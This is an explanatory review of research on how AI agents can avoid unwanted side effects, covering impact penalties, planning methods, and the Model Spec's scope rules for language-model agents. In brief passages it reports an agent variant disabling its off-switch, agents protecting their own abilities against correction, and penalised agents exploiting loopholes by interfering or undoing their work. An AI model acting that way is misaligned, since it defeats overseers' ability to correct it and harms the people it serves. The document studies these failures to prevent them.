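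All these agents learned from scratch inside a game, and the figures are now six years old or more. Recent papers have extended the method. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory* (2025) describes an agent that estimates the value of imagined situations and receives a penalty equal to the average of the losses an action causes, compared with doing nothing at that step. Like the version of Turner and colleagues' agent that disabled its off-switch in 2019, it counts only losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusts the weight λ while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This improves on guessing λ, but someone still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

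### An objective that arrives late

The penalties were motivated by a scenario in which designers give an agent a faulty objective, notice the fault and correct it. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) makes this scenario precise. A human knows the true reward function, while the agent knows only a probability distribution over candidates. At a random moment the human tells the agent which one is true, and the agent pursues it from then on. The problem is how the agent should behave before that moment.

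If the message arrives with a fixed probability p at each step, the agent should act as if its reward were

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)],$$

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The first term is the average reward of the present state over all the candidates. The second is the average of what the agent could earn from that state if it learned the true one now.

Suppose that driving through the vase leads to a state with an average reward of 1 and an average attainable value of 5, while going round it leads to a state with averages of 0.5 and 10. If p is 0.01, the two states are worth 1.04 and about 0.6, so the robot drives through. If p is 0.2, they are worth 1.8 and 2.4, so it goes round. Keeping options open is therefore worthwhile for an agent that expects a correction within a few steps, but not for one that expects to wait a hundred.

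The researchers can rewrite the solution to look like an impact penalty with an inaction baseline, where p/(1 − p) replaces λ and equals 0.25 at p = 0.2. But the idle agent in the comparison does the same thing whatever the real agent does, so the baseline lowers the total of every plan equally and changes no decision. The theory therefore justifies preserving abilities but not any choice of baseline. In the two-state world with the dish on the belt, an agent with this reward would still have a reason to keep the dish from the diner. Turner and colleagues concede that choosing the baseline, and choosing between losses and absolute changes, remains "more of an art than a science".

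They also warn that an agent that protects its own abilities may prevent people from correcting it. The model leaves out this risk, because the human's message always gets through and the agent can't influence its timing.

To test AUP by this standard, they let an agent act for 10 steps, gave it a new objective and added up its reward from before and after the change. They drew 1,000 random objectives. In the world with the box, AUP did better than an agent without a penalty on 78 per cent of them. In a world where the agent may bump into a pacing person, it did better on only 49 per cent. The researchers don't know why, but most random objectives may not depend on whether the agent has bumped into somebody. On the objective that rewards reaching the goal and punishes the side effect, AUP was far ahead in both worlds, as one would expect of a method designed for such cases. The results make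 it doubtful that random objectives always stand in for the ones people have.

### Are such measures any use?

One objection is that these penalties apply to good side effects too. In an example that TurnTrout quotes from Jessica Taylor and colleagues, an AI builds a house for a homeless family. It shouldn't tear down the neighbours' houses for materials, but the family's life should change a great deal. A penalty on change applies to both effects, and a larger task reward makes up only for those the designer has foreseen.

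A useful measure probably also has to draw on human values. Suppose an AI eradicates a disease. Every state in which somebody has the disease becomes unreachable, so relative reachability records a loss, as it does when a robot breaks a vase. If half of the described states contain the disease, the penalty is 0.5 in both cases. To treat them differently, the measure would need to include the fact that people want vases and don't want the disease.

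A commenter on TurnTrout's post went further, arguing that some instructions, such as "make money" or "win this war", can't be carried out without many side effects. To follow them acceptably, the commenter argued, an AI needs a detailed model of what its user values, and an AI with such a model can avoid bad side effects without a separate penalty. TurnTrout replied that designers may not know whether the model is right. They would want an impact penalty, like an off-switch, as a second safeguard in case the AI's goals are wrong.

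That answer seems right to me as far as it goes, but it lowers the claim.

A second safeguard may be crude, but it shouldn't make a well-behaved AI worse. Another commenter, Abram, argued that whitelisting would, because an AI with good goals would then try to reduce everybody's impact and not only its own. He also feared that methods which save vases but fail for very capable systems would give people a false sense of security and draw money away from harder problems. TurnTrout answered that he had pointed out where his method breaks down, and that working through such failures might lead people who care about household robots to the deeper problem. Abram later apologised for his tone towards a newcomer but still held that such work is best presented as exploration.

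The more practical replies use some information about human values, but less than a complete reward function would need. Krakovna and colleagues propose learning from human feedback how much each state or future task matters. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using those skills as the auxiliary goals for its next job. TurnTrout's agent could detect that one forbidden change is blocking many good plans and ask a person to add it to the list of allowed changes. All three depend on people supplying the right examples, though a missing example does less harm than an omission from a hand-written list of prohibitions.

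In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues raise another doubt about their own programme. Even with a correct formula for trading off a task against its side effects, researchers would still need to know how to train an AI to care about that trade-off. Turner and colleagues expect most of the work towards a low-impact superintelligence to be in understanding how trained systems generalise.

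## 2021 to 2026: side effects in symbolic planning and in language-model agents

In 2021, researchers who work with the logicians' tools took up the problem of side effects. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto had written her doctorate under Raymond Reiter, who devised successor state axioms. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, Klassen and McIlraith asked how a STRIPS planner could avoid damage that its goal doesn't mention. They published a fuller paper with Christian Muise and Jarvis Xu in 2022.

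Klassen and McIlraith were motivated by AI safety. They start with the vase example of Amodei and colleagues and credit work on agents that preserve attainable utility or future tasks as their inspiration. They draw their methods from logic and planning, using the STRIPS rule that facts not listed in an action's effects persist, which they call the frame assumption, and a theorem of Reiter's about reasoning backwards from a goal.

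### Counting changed facts

Klassen and McIlraith give the usual idea of a side effect an exact form for STRIPS. Let I be the set of fluents true at the start, G the set that the goal requires, and δ(I, π) the set true after plan π. A fluent f is a side effect if

$$f \in \delta(I,\pi), \quad f \notin I, \quad f \notin G,$$

and ¬f is a side effect if f was in I but is missing from δ(I, π). Suppose the robot starts in {box at left, vase intact, lamp on} with the goal {box at right}. The straight route has two side effects, ¬(box at left) and ¬(vase intact). The detour has only the first.

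The simplest objective is a plan with as few side effects as possible, which they call a fluent-preserving plan. It uses the starting state as the baseline and measures deviation by counting side effects. They note that the naivety Amodei and colleagues saw in this baseline matters less in classical planning, because there is nobody to interfere with.

Winslett minimised changes to determine the state that results from an action. In fluent-preserving planning, the frame assumption already determines that state, and the planner minimises changes across possible plans.

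### Other agents' goals and plans

Klassen and McIlraith wanted a general test of harm that didn't require designers to weight the fluents by hand. They argue that whether a change is bad often depends on whom it affects. If a robot keeps a screwdriver after finishing its job, this may suit the robot but not others who need the screwdriver. An agent that preserves only its own abilities can miss such harm. For example, a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter agents can't.

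They assume that the planner acts first and others act afterwards, like housemates who take turns cooking in one kitchen. The designer supplies a list H of goals that the others might have. A plan has a "goal side effect" on agent i if i could have reached a goal g from the starting state but can't reach it from the final state. The score to minimise is

$$\sum_{(g,i)\in H} w(g,i)\cdot[\,g \text{ is out of reach for } i \text{ after } \pi\,],$$

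where the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. If each weight w is the probability that the next agent is i and wants g, the best plan is the one most likely to leave that agent unhindered. The weights can also represent importance, for a designer who wants to keep options open that nobody is likely to use.

A third objective is to break as few of the other agents' plans as possible. Making a goal unreachable breaks every plan for reaching it. An agent whose usual plan is broken may still be able to reach its goal, but it has to work out another plan.

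Their main example is a grid in which a robot truck has to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil in every cell it touches, and animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route to the factory puts all three goals out of reach. The truck can clean up to three cells, and in one plan it cleans enough for the beaver to reach the tree and the raccoon to reach the fountain. This plan puts only the wood out of reach, but it breaks two of the animals' plans, because the raccoon has to find a new path to the fountain.

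### Side effects as costs

Klassen and McIlraith rewrite each problem so that existing software for finding lowest-cost plans can solve it. To find a fluent-preserving plan, they add an action called *end*, which is possible only once the original goal holds and after which the robot can't act. For each fluent outside the goal, they add two bookkeeping actions, a tick and a cross. The tick has cost 0 and is possible only if the fluent still has its starting value, while the cross has cost 1 and is possible only if the value has changed. The new goal is that every such fluent has a tick or a cross.

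The straight route incurs penalties for two crosses, one for "box at left" and one for "vase intact". The detour incurs only the "box at left" penalty, so the planner chooses the detour. Every plan incurs that penalty, so it doesn't affect the choice.

This scheme does not penalize ordinary actions, so the planner would accept a detour of a thousand steps to save the vase. It also cannot leave the box where it is, because *end* requires the goal. An agent with an impact penalty can choose to do nothing if every way of doing the task is too damaging. A fluent-preserving planner does the task if any plan achieves it, however much the least damaging plan destroys. In Weld and Etzioni's terms, it puts the goal above tidiness and has no constraint that ranks above the goal.

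To count broken plans, the planner has to determine whether another agent's plan would still work. Klassen and McIlraith do this with regression, a way of working backwards from a goal. If the fluents in φ must be true after action a, then the fluents that must be true before it are

$$R(\varphi,a) = (\varphi \setminus \mathrm{Add}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Pre}(a),$$

provided that a deletes nothing in φ. Pre(a) is the set of a's preconditions. Suppose a colleague plans to fill the vase with water and then put flowers in it. Before the last step, the vase must be intact and full of water, and the flowers must be at hand. Before the filling, the vase must be intact and the flowers at hand, since filling supplies the water. By Reiter's theorem, the colleague's plan works exactly if these last two facts hold when the robot has finished.

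"Flowers at hand" stays on the list because filling a vase doesn't supply flowers, so they must have been there already. This reasoning applies the law of inertia backwards in time. A technique from the logics of action thus helps to avoid side effects, although it isn't used to define them.

For lost goals, the planner must search for a plan because it has none to check. The rewritten problem includes an action that copies the state at the end of the robot's plan. The planner then acts for each of the other agents in turn, restoring the copied state between attempts. It incurs a penalty equal to the weight of each goal it abandons.

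### What the planners saved

Klassen and McIlraith tested these methods on the wildlife grid and on nine problems adapted from International Planning Competition benchmarks. The following results are totals over the ten problems.

| What the planner minimised | Changed fluents | Others' plans broken, of 52 | Others' goals lost, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary planning) | 77 | 40 | 6 |
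| Changed fluents | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Broken plans | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Lost goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

The planners found optimal plans, so any way of doing these tasks would have broken at least 11 plans and lost at least one goal. Minimising changed fluents helped the other agents only a little, and Klassen and McIlraith warn that even this benefit may be anecdotal. On the wildlife grid, it cut the changed fluents from 17 to 13 but did not help the animals reach any of the three goals. An oily cell counts the same whether or not a beaver needs to cross it. In one benchmark problem, minimising changed fluents made a goal unreachable that was still reachable after the ordinary plan.

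The ordinary planner took about half a second per problem, while the others took 6 to 100 seconds, including the time to rewrite the problem. When the researchers gave one problem two and then three copies of each object, rewriting alone went from taking 0.9 seconds to about 10 and then 50.

The method considers only what the next agent can do immediately after the robot finishes, and it doesn't handle agents who act at the same time. It also depends on the list H, because a robot that protects the listed goals may do more damage to goals that nobody listed. Klassen and McIlraith add that somebody could use the same techniques to find plans that deliberately restrict other agents.

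### Why handwritten models hid the problem

Klassen and McIlraith remark that planning researchers seem to have overlooked incomplete goals, although Weld and Etzioni had raised the problem in 1994 with a softbot told to free disk space. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise attribute this to researchers typically writing the model and the goal together for one task, so that the goal covered everything in the model that mattered. Someone writing a box-moving problem would include the positions of the box and leave out the vase. Without a fluent for the vase, even a plan that drives through it has no side effect on it in the model. The softbot's designers had described UNIX commands that would serve many different goals, which may be why they met the problem early.

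If a program learns its model from data, the person who states the goal may not know which fluents the model contains, or may misread them, for example by misjudging how small an object must be for the fluent "small" to apply. The model may also wrongly show a side effect as impossible. Untrained users may expect a planner to understand, without being told, that it mustn't injure anyone, and Klassen and colleagues think this expectation could grow if software turns ordinary sentences into planning goals.

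Klassen and colleagues expect learned models to make incomplete goals more common. But a general-purpose model may include a fluent for whether a vase is broken, which would let a planner avoid a side effect the user never considered. This works only if the learning program records more effects of each action than one task requires. Klassen and colleagues also call for safety benchmarks, because the standard planning benchmarks assume that the goal includes everything people want.

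### What other people know and believe

The same group applied the idea of protecting other agents to reinforcement learning. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) add a term to the agent's reward for the future reward that other agents can expect. Depending on the weight of this term, the agent's behaviour ranges from selfish to selfless.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the idea of side effects to changes in what others know or believe. If somebody secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, the others still expect cake after dinner. A robot that moves objects can leave people ignorant of where the objects are. Even a true belief can do harm. If a virtual assistant tells someone during a pandemic that the mall is open, the person may go there and catch the disease.

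The people who expect the cake are reasoning by the law of inertia. This default is usually reliable, but it fails when a robot moves things unseen.

In Klassen and colleagues' method, the robot acts first and a human acts afterwards. Let h be what the human has observed, s the state that the robot leaves behind, and V(h, s) the reward that the human can then expect. V depends on both because the human decides on the basis of h, while the outcome depends on s. With the discount factor set to 1, as in their experiments, the robot's extra reward on finishing is

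$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[V(h,s)],$$

where α is a weight and the average is over the goals and habits that the human might have.

They tested this in a small simulated kitchen. The robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from another, cooks, and then has to put everything away. The human will look for either the utensils or the dishes, which the robot considers equally likely, and can't see the robot's actions or into closed cupboards. Putting everything in the corner cupboard earns the robot 4 more points than returning each item to its place. But a human who wants the dishes then loses 7 points looking for them, so the average loss is 3.5. With α at 4.01, that average loss reduces the robot's reward by about 14 points, so it returns everything to its place.

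The table gives the points that the human lost in five versions of the experiment.

| What the robot's reward includes | Human wants dishes | Human wants utensils | Human wants dishes and checks one cupboard | Wet floor | Expired food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the robot's task | 7 | 0 | task fails | 10 | 8 |
| Human's reward, as if the human saw everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Human's reward, given what the human has seen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

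In the wet-floor version, the robot's shortest path knocks over the warning sign, and the human slips. In the last version, the robot leaves a cupboard open, and the human sees food inside, doesn't notice that it has expired, and gets sick. A robot that considers what the human sees goes around the sign and closes the cupboard.

These are demonstrations, and the researchers wrote the human's possible behaviour by hand. In all five versions the best robot leaves things much as it found them, which a penalty on changed fluents would also encourage. The two approaches would differ if the robot had to move the dishes permanently. A note on the cupboard would then help the human but add to the penalty on changed fluents.

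The robot avoids causing a false belief only if the belief lowers the human's expected reward. It also has a reason to improve the human's situation, which a designer may not want. To remedy this, Klassen and colleagues propose capping the extra reward at the starting state's value for the human, which applies a starting-state baseline to another agent's prospects.

### Rules for language-model agents

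Agents built on language models receive the kind of incomplete goal that Klassen and colleagues had in mind. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and as an agent it can edit files, run commands and send messages. An instruction such as "Fix the memory leak in the image processing function" leaves almost everything on the computer unmentioned. The agent also has no fixed list of fluents to count, so it has to judge which changes the user would object to.

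Developers of these agents have published rules for them, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). In the October 2025 edition, a model may act on its own only within an agreed scope, which determines which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI wants a record of the scope that software can check, with entries for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time. Every scope must include a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. The model may not go outside the scope even if that seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't complete the task within the scope, it should tell the user and ask for approval.

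Within the scope, OpenAI wants the model to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to keep each action in proportion to its purpose. Its examples of side effects include deleting files, sending emails and spending money. Even generating text counts, because it uses the user's time and money. The model should prefer changes that it can easily undo itself. Before an irreversible step, it can limit the damage from a failure by making a backup or doing a trial run. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters, it should offer to archive the emails instead and to show the user the list of newsletters first. Weld and Etzioni's planner used a similar repair when it copied a manuscript to tape before deleting it.

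The priorities are similar too. The user's goal ranks below the scope, as it once ranked below dont-disturb, and within the scope the model weighs the goal against side effects. But a scope lists what the agent may do, like TurnTrout's whitelist, so if it omits something, the user may only have to answer an extra question. Too many questions are also a problem, because OpenAI expects that people who have to confirm trivial actions may start to approve everything automatically.

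OpenAI also forbids its models from pursuing goals of their own, including good ones. A model may advise a user about a conflict with a colleague but must never contact the colleague on its own initiative. The rule excludes the kind of vigilant agent that Weld and Etzioni distrusted.

### Surprise instead of a baseline

These rules contain no impact penalty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance on side effects as a decision rubric, which a model should balance against other aims such as finishing the task quickly. The rubric has no weight like β or λ and no state of the world for comparison.

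The user's expectations come closest to serving as a baseline. One of OpenAI's two guiding principles is to minimise "bad surprises", which it defines as unexpected, lasting and harmful results of actions that the user may not have meant to allow. By this standard, a large change is acceptable if the user expected it, even though a smaller, unexpected one may not be. The standard also discourages some behaviour that impact penalties can reward, such as putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt or taking a dish from a hungry customer to keep the room as it was, because either would surprise the user. But to apply the standard, a model must know what people expect and what they would consider harmful. Armstrong had hoped that a penalty on impact would make much of that knowledge unnecessary.

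In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to have good values in the way that a person can have good values and also be extremely good at their job. An agent with such values would avoid breaking the vase even without a rule against it.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its document. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and training can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

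With the 2026 post, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a small set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. OpenAI considers the results evidence of real and broad improvement over time, although part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. It also instructs its models to treat side effects as real even in what looks like a test, so that test results reflect behaviour in use. However, the company wrote both the rules and the tests, and a few scenarios can't establish how often an agent makes unrequested changes in months of ordinary work.

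To measure that, an evaluator still needs a baseline. If the evaluator compares a folder of code before and after the agent's work, the baseline is the starting state, so a colleague's edits to the folder in the meantime would count against the agent.

The evaluator also has to decide which changes the task required, since fixing a memory leak in one function may mean altering another that the user never mentioned. In a small planning problem, the evaluator can identify these changes by computing a fluent-preserving plan, which achieves the goal with the fewest changes. Few real code bases come with the model needed to compute such a plan.

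## One room under both defaults: what carries over and what does not

Four facts about a room are enough to compare the law of inertia with the impact penalties. A robot has to deliver a box, a vase stands on the direct route, a person is about to eat lunch, and a lamp is on a timer. The fluents are "box delivered", "vase intact", "food uneaten" and "lamp on". The room starts at 0,1,1,1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

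The example lasts six steps. The person eats at step 2 and the timer turns the lamp off at step 3, unless the robot prevents it. Delivering the box takes two steps if the robot drives through the vase and three if it goes around it. If the robot stands still throughout, the room ends in state 0,1,0,0.

The robot has four plans. In the careful plan it carries the box round the vase and then stands still. In the hasty plan it drives through the vase. In the interfering plan it takes the plate away at step 2, unplugs the timer at step 3, and then delivers the box the long way round. In the undoing plan it delivers the box carefully, collects its reward at step 3, and carries the box back. The penalty is the number of changed fluents.

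| Plan | Final state | Penalty from the starting state | Penalty from inaction | Stepwise penalty, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1,1,0,0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hasty | 1,0,0,0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Interfering | 1,1,1,1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Undoing | 0,1,0,0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The starting-state and inaction columns compare only final states. The stepwise column adds up six comparisons, each between the result of the robot's action at one step and what would have happened if it had stood still for that step.

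Suppose a delivery earns 1 point and each changed fluent subtracts 0.2. With the starting-state baseline, the interfering plan scores highest with 0.8 points, and the careful plan gets 0.4. With the inaction baseline, the undoing plan scores highest with the full point, and the careful plan gets 0.8. The careful plan scores highest only with the stepwise baseline. Even then, the robot could take the plate at step 1 and unplug the timer at step 2, before either event is due, and get the same score as the careful plan. Standing still at those steps would also have left the food uneaten and the lamp on, so the penalty would count only one changed fluent, as it does for the careful plan.

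### A false prediction that the robot makes true

Suppose a reasoner applies the law of inertia to the same room, with information only about what the robot's own actions do. To predict the room after a careful delivery, it changes "box delivered" to true, carries the other three facts over, and gets 1,1,1,1. The room actually ends at 1,1,0,0. The prediction is wrong about the food and the lamp because the reasoner has no information about lunch or the timer.

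The interfering robot brings about exactly the predicted state. In this room, the starting-state penalty is the number of facts the robot's actions change, according to the action descriptions, plus the number of facts the naive prediction gets wrong. The penalty is 1 + 2 for the careful plan, 2 + 2 for the hasty plan, 0 + 2 for the undoing plan, and 1 + 0 for the interfering plan. A reasoner can reduce its prediction errors by learning about lunch, but a robot with this penalty can also reduce them by cancelling lunch.

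### What carries over

Both defaults save writing, since one law replaces all the frame axioms and one penalty replaces a list of prohibitions that nobody could finish. On AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, Krakovna described research on side effects as a minimal form of giving machines human values, because a general rule such as "have little impact" may be easier to capture than everything people want. With either default, though, somebody still has to choose the fluents, and the answers depend heavily on that choice.

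The room can also be described with "the meal is undisturbed" in place of "food uneaten" and "the lamp follows its timer" in place of "lamp on". It again starts at 0,1,1,1. After a careful delivery it now ends at 1,1,1,1, so the naive prediction is correct. The interfering plan ends at 1,1,0,0. Measured from the starting state, the four penalties become 1, 2, 3 and 0, the same figures that the inaction baseline gave before. Changing the vocabulary therefore had the same effect on these penalties as changing the baseline, and it also corrected the prediction. According to an unsigned note filed with VAL's abstract of 1985, inertial predictions depend on language. Amodei and colleagues found the same dependence in penalties with their example of a spinning fan.

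The new fluents work because the designer chose them knowing about the meal and the timer. They can also encode what people want. In the interview, Krakovna recalled Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool as it passes. If the water is ordinary, nobody minds, but if it is special in some way, the spill matters. A description that records only "bucket full" treats the two spills alike. Krakovna doubted that anyone could build a useful impact measure without information about human preferences. She thought this information could be included in the description of the world or in the weights on the options that the agent should preserve.

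Lindner and colleagues describe an industrial version, in which an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little toxic waste and another produces a lot of harmless oxygen, so the system prefers the toxic reaction. Increasing the penalty only makes the system shut the plant down.

Penalties depend on the choice of fluents in one way that the logics mostly avoid. If the designer adds "window lit", which is true exactly when the lamp is on, the penalty counts the change twice when the lamp goes out. The logics minimise change by comparing sets of changes by inclusion, so adding a fluent that always changes together with another doesn't affect which sets are smallest.

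Fodor used fridgeons to raise the general question of which vocabularies are reasonable. According to the article *Frame Problem*, McDermott, Hayes and other AI researchers protested that such questions were unrelated to the original frame problem. For a logic that covers one room, they have a point, because the designer can pick some fluents, make predictions and look at the room. If the lamp is off when the theory implies that it is on, the fluents or the axioms need revising. A penalty does not imply anything about the lamp's state, so the designer cannot test it this way and has to watch what the robot does.

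Both defaults also need a model of outside events. If the designer treats the meal and the timer as natural actions, which occur when they are due whatever the robot does, the axioms for the food and the lamp become

$$uneaten(result(a,s)) \equiv uneaten(s) \land a \neq eat,$$

$$on(result(a,s)) \equiv on(s) \land a \neq timeout.$$

For a careful delivery, a history with *eat* at step 2 and *timeout* at step 3 then ends at 1,1,0,0. Without the robot's actions, the same axioms give 0,1,0,0, the inaction baseline. One more axiom, that *eat* is possible only while the plate is on the table, lets the reasoner predict what happens if the robot takes the plate. A penalty designer using a Markov decision process needs the same information in the transition function.

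The interfering plan is also an unwanted minimum, like the history of the Yale shooting problem in which the gun unloads itself. McCarthy's *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984) gives a purer case. Its axioms state that things normally can't fly, that birds are an exception, and that ostriches and penguins are exceptions among birds. McCarthy has to specify what the reasoner may vary as it looks for the smallest set of exceptions. The answers are sensible if it may vary only which things are abnormal and which can fly. If it may also vary which things are birds, ostriches, penguins and canaries, the smallest set is empty, and the reasoner concludes that there are no birds.

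McCarthy found that adding the facts "Tweety is a canary" and "Joe is an ostrich" restores the expected answers, since the reasoner can't conclude that a bird named in the axioms doesn't exist. But a robot with a penalty for every exception could minimize its penalty by getting rid of Tweety. The designer of a logic decides what may vary, while the robot can change anything in the room that it can reach.

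### Evidence and price

Evidence defeats a default. If the robot sees an empty plate after step 2, it has to drop the prediction that the food is uneaten. Similarly, in McCarthy's probabilistic reading, a default treats an exception as having an infinitesimal probability, and if the exception turns up, the reasoner switches to the probabilities that apply in that case. He noted that circumscription cannot weigh evidence and suits cases where the information allows a snap decision.

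A penalty on side effects is weighed against the reward for the task. With a penalty of 0.2 points per changed fact, the agent breaks the vase if a client offers 0.3 extra points for faster delivery, but not if the client offers 0.1. Observing the room does not cancel the penalty, and a larger offer does not change whether the plate is empty.

One reply is to treat the reward as evidence too. Turner and colleagues suggested that the penalty's weight loosely expresses how much the designer suspects that the reward is wrong. Lindner and colleagues develop this in Bayesian terms: the penalty encodes a prior belief that changes are unwelcome, and the weight controls how far the reward can move the agent away from that belief. On this reading, the client's 0.3 points are evidence that speed matters more than the vase. That is plausible if the client has seen the vase, but much less plausible if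 the client wrote the reward in another building, and the reward is 0.3 points in both cases.

Lindner and colleagues also describe the weight as the exchange rate between reward and side effects that makes an agent behave as if it had a fixed limit. Suppose the agent may change at most one fact, compared with doing nothing, and the undoing plan is not available. It then chooses the careful plan whatever the client offers. A penalty gives the same result only if its weight is above 0.3 for this client, and higher for a more generous one. A limit is not traded off against reward, which makes it more like a default, but it also cannot be overridden.

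Their third suggestion seems the best answer. The agent could treat a high penalty as a sign to ask the designer, instead of subtracting it from its reward. The robot stops in front of the vase and asks whether it may drive through. The default "Leave the vase alone" then holds until somebody says otherwise, and a plain answer settles the matter, just as seeing the empty plate settles the question about the food. The two cases still differ, because the answer is evidence about a wish, and it affects what the robot does only if the robot has some reason to act on wishes.

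### A robot that can predict everything

A robot that has memorized the table of plans does not need the law of inertia, but without a penalty it still drives through the vase. Safety researchers define side effects so that this is the central case. Amodei and colleagues class side effects as accidents caused by a wrong objective, which would do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Lindner and colleagues count only the side effects that would remain if an oracle supplied the best policy for the given reward. Damage that a robot does while it is still learning is a separate problem, called safe exploration.

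The logician can fairly reply that it is odd to assume a perfect model. Four fluents give 16 states, and a designer can list what every action does in each. Forty fluents give about a trillion states, too many to list, so any usable model of such a room needs a concise way to represent that most actions leave most things unchanged. A designer who claims not to need the law of inertia because the transition function is known has probably used the law to write that function.

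A better reply in defense of the analogy is that the world the robot models contains people. A complete model of the room would include the fact that Alice, who lives there, will be upset if the vase breaks. The designer then doesn't need to list what Alice cares about, because the robot can predict it, and only has to give the robot a reason to take it into account. This turns most of the vase problem into a problem of inference. The designer still has to supply that one short preference, since a robot can predict that Alice will be upset and break the vase anyway.

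### Looking for loopholes

An agent under a penalty searches for plans that keep the penalty low. In the room, it finds interference or offsetting, depending on the baseline. A more capable agent has more plans to choose from and may find a loophole that a weaker one missed, so a weak agent's good behavior doesn't show that the penalty is sound.

Logics of action differ from side-effect penalties here because the axioms alone determine which histories are possible. Hanks and McDermott's axioms for the Yale shooting problem allowed the unwanted history from the start, and a faster theorem prover would reach the same conclusions sooner without adding any histories. A proof that a set of axioms has only one model, the intended one, likewise remains valid.

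Loopholes in penalties are hard to find by thought alone. Filan said in the interview that he had reread his blog post about such measures and realised he was wrong about what relative reachability does in one of his examples. Krakovna said she ran her measures in small simulated worlds because otherwise the idea of impact was not really grounded for her. Hanks and McDermott had asked for the same discipline in work on defaults.

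The contrast is weaker than it seems, however, because circumscription also searches every history that fits the axioms, and it can select a strange history just as an agent can select a strange plan. A planner that uses the logic can also be drawn to a mistake in the description, as an agent is drawn to a loophole. If "vase intact" is missing from the list of facts that the straight route deletes, a planner that looks for a quick plan with few changes will pick that route, because the description does not count the broken vase as a change.

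The remaining difference is in how one finds out that something went wrong. The planner's theory implies a whole vase, but there are shards on the floor, so anyone who checks the theory against the room will see the conflict. The interfering robot delivers the box with a penalty of 1, exactly as the designer's formula predicts, so only the person who has had no lunch can notice the problem.

### Why leave things as they are?

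Inertia relies on things rarely changing. Tracking four fluents over six steps requires 24 predictions. If the reasoner observes the room after every step of a careful delivery, predicting no change is right 22 times and wrong only about the food at step 2 and the lamp at step 3. If it predicts the final state from the initial one, it gets two of the four fluents wrong. The default works well over short stretches and gets worse with time, and its accuracy does not depend on anyone's preferences about the lamp.

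The penalty depends on a different premise, that people have mostly arranged things as they want them. Shah and colleagues built a method on this premise, in which a robot tries to infer what people want from how they have arranged the room.

In their set-up a person called Alice has been acting in the room for T steps before the robot arrives. The robot sees only the state she leaves, s₀. Its designers describe states by features, such as the number of broken vases, and assume that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ. Alice is not perfect. She chooses each action with a probability proportional to eᑫ, where q is the reward she can expect after it, so she usually avoids bad choices and is nearly indifferent between close ones. The robot then looks for the weights that make the observed state most likely:

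$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta).$$

In a simplified case, an unbroken vase is evidence that Alice cares about vases. Suppose she has crossed the room five times and could each time have gone through the vase or round it. If she doesn't care about vases, she goes round with probability 1/2, and the vase survives all five crossings with probability 1/32, or about 0.03. If she loses 2 points for breaking it, she goes round with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88, and the vase survives with probability 0.53. An intact vase is therefore about 17 times as likely if she cares, and almost 300 times as likely after ten crossings. Carpets don't provide this evidence, because the room looks the same whether or not Alice walked on them.

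Shah and colleagues add the inferred weights to the task reward to get the robot's full reward, θ_Alice + λθ_spec, where λ sets how much the task counts. They compared this robot with one that had only the task reward, one with a penalty for differing from the starting state, and one with the relative reachability penalty and an inaction baseline.

| Simulated room | Task reward only | Starting-state penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
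|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no task reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs batteries, task reward complete | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Train needs batteries, task reward omits the train | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
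| Vase that Alice had no reason to pass | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The apple and battery rooms require behaviour that no penalty can produce. In the apple room, the basket holds two apples and the robot knows it was empty when Alice began, so it infers that she wants apples in the basket and keeps picking. In the battery room, the toy train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery within ten steps. One of the two batteries is gone and the train is still running, so the robot infers that Alice wants the train to run and puts in the other battery. The penalised agents treat using up a battery as a side effect.

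In the last room, Alice's shortest way to her goal runs nowhere near the vase, so its survival is no evidence of her wishes, and the robot breaks it. When the researchers tell the robot that Alice might have started anywhere, it considers histories in which she could have broken the vase, and goes around it. The penalised agents avoid the vase in either case because they presume that every existing thing is worth keeping, so they are more careful than the robot but have less reason to be.

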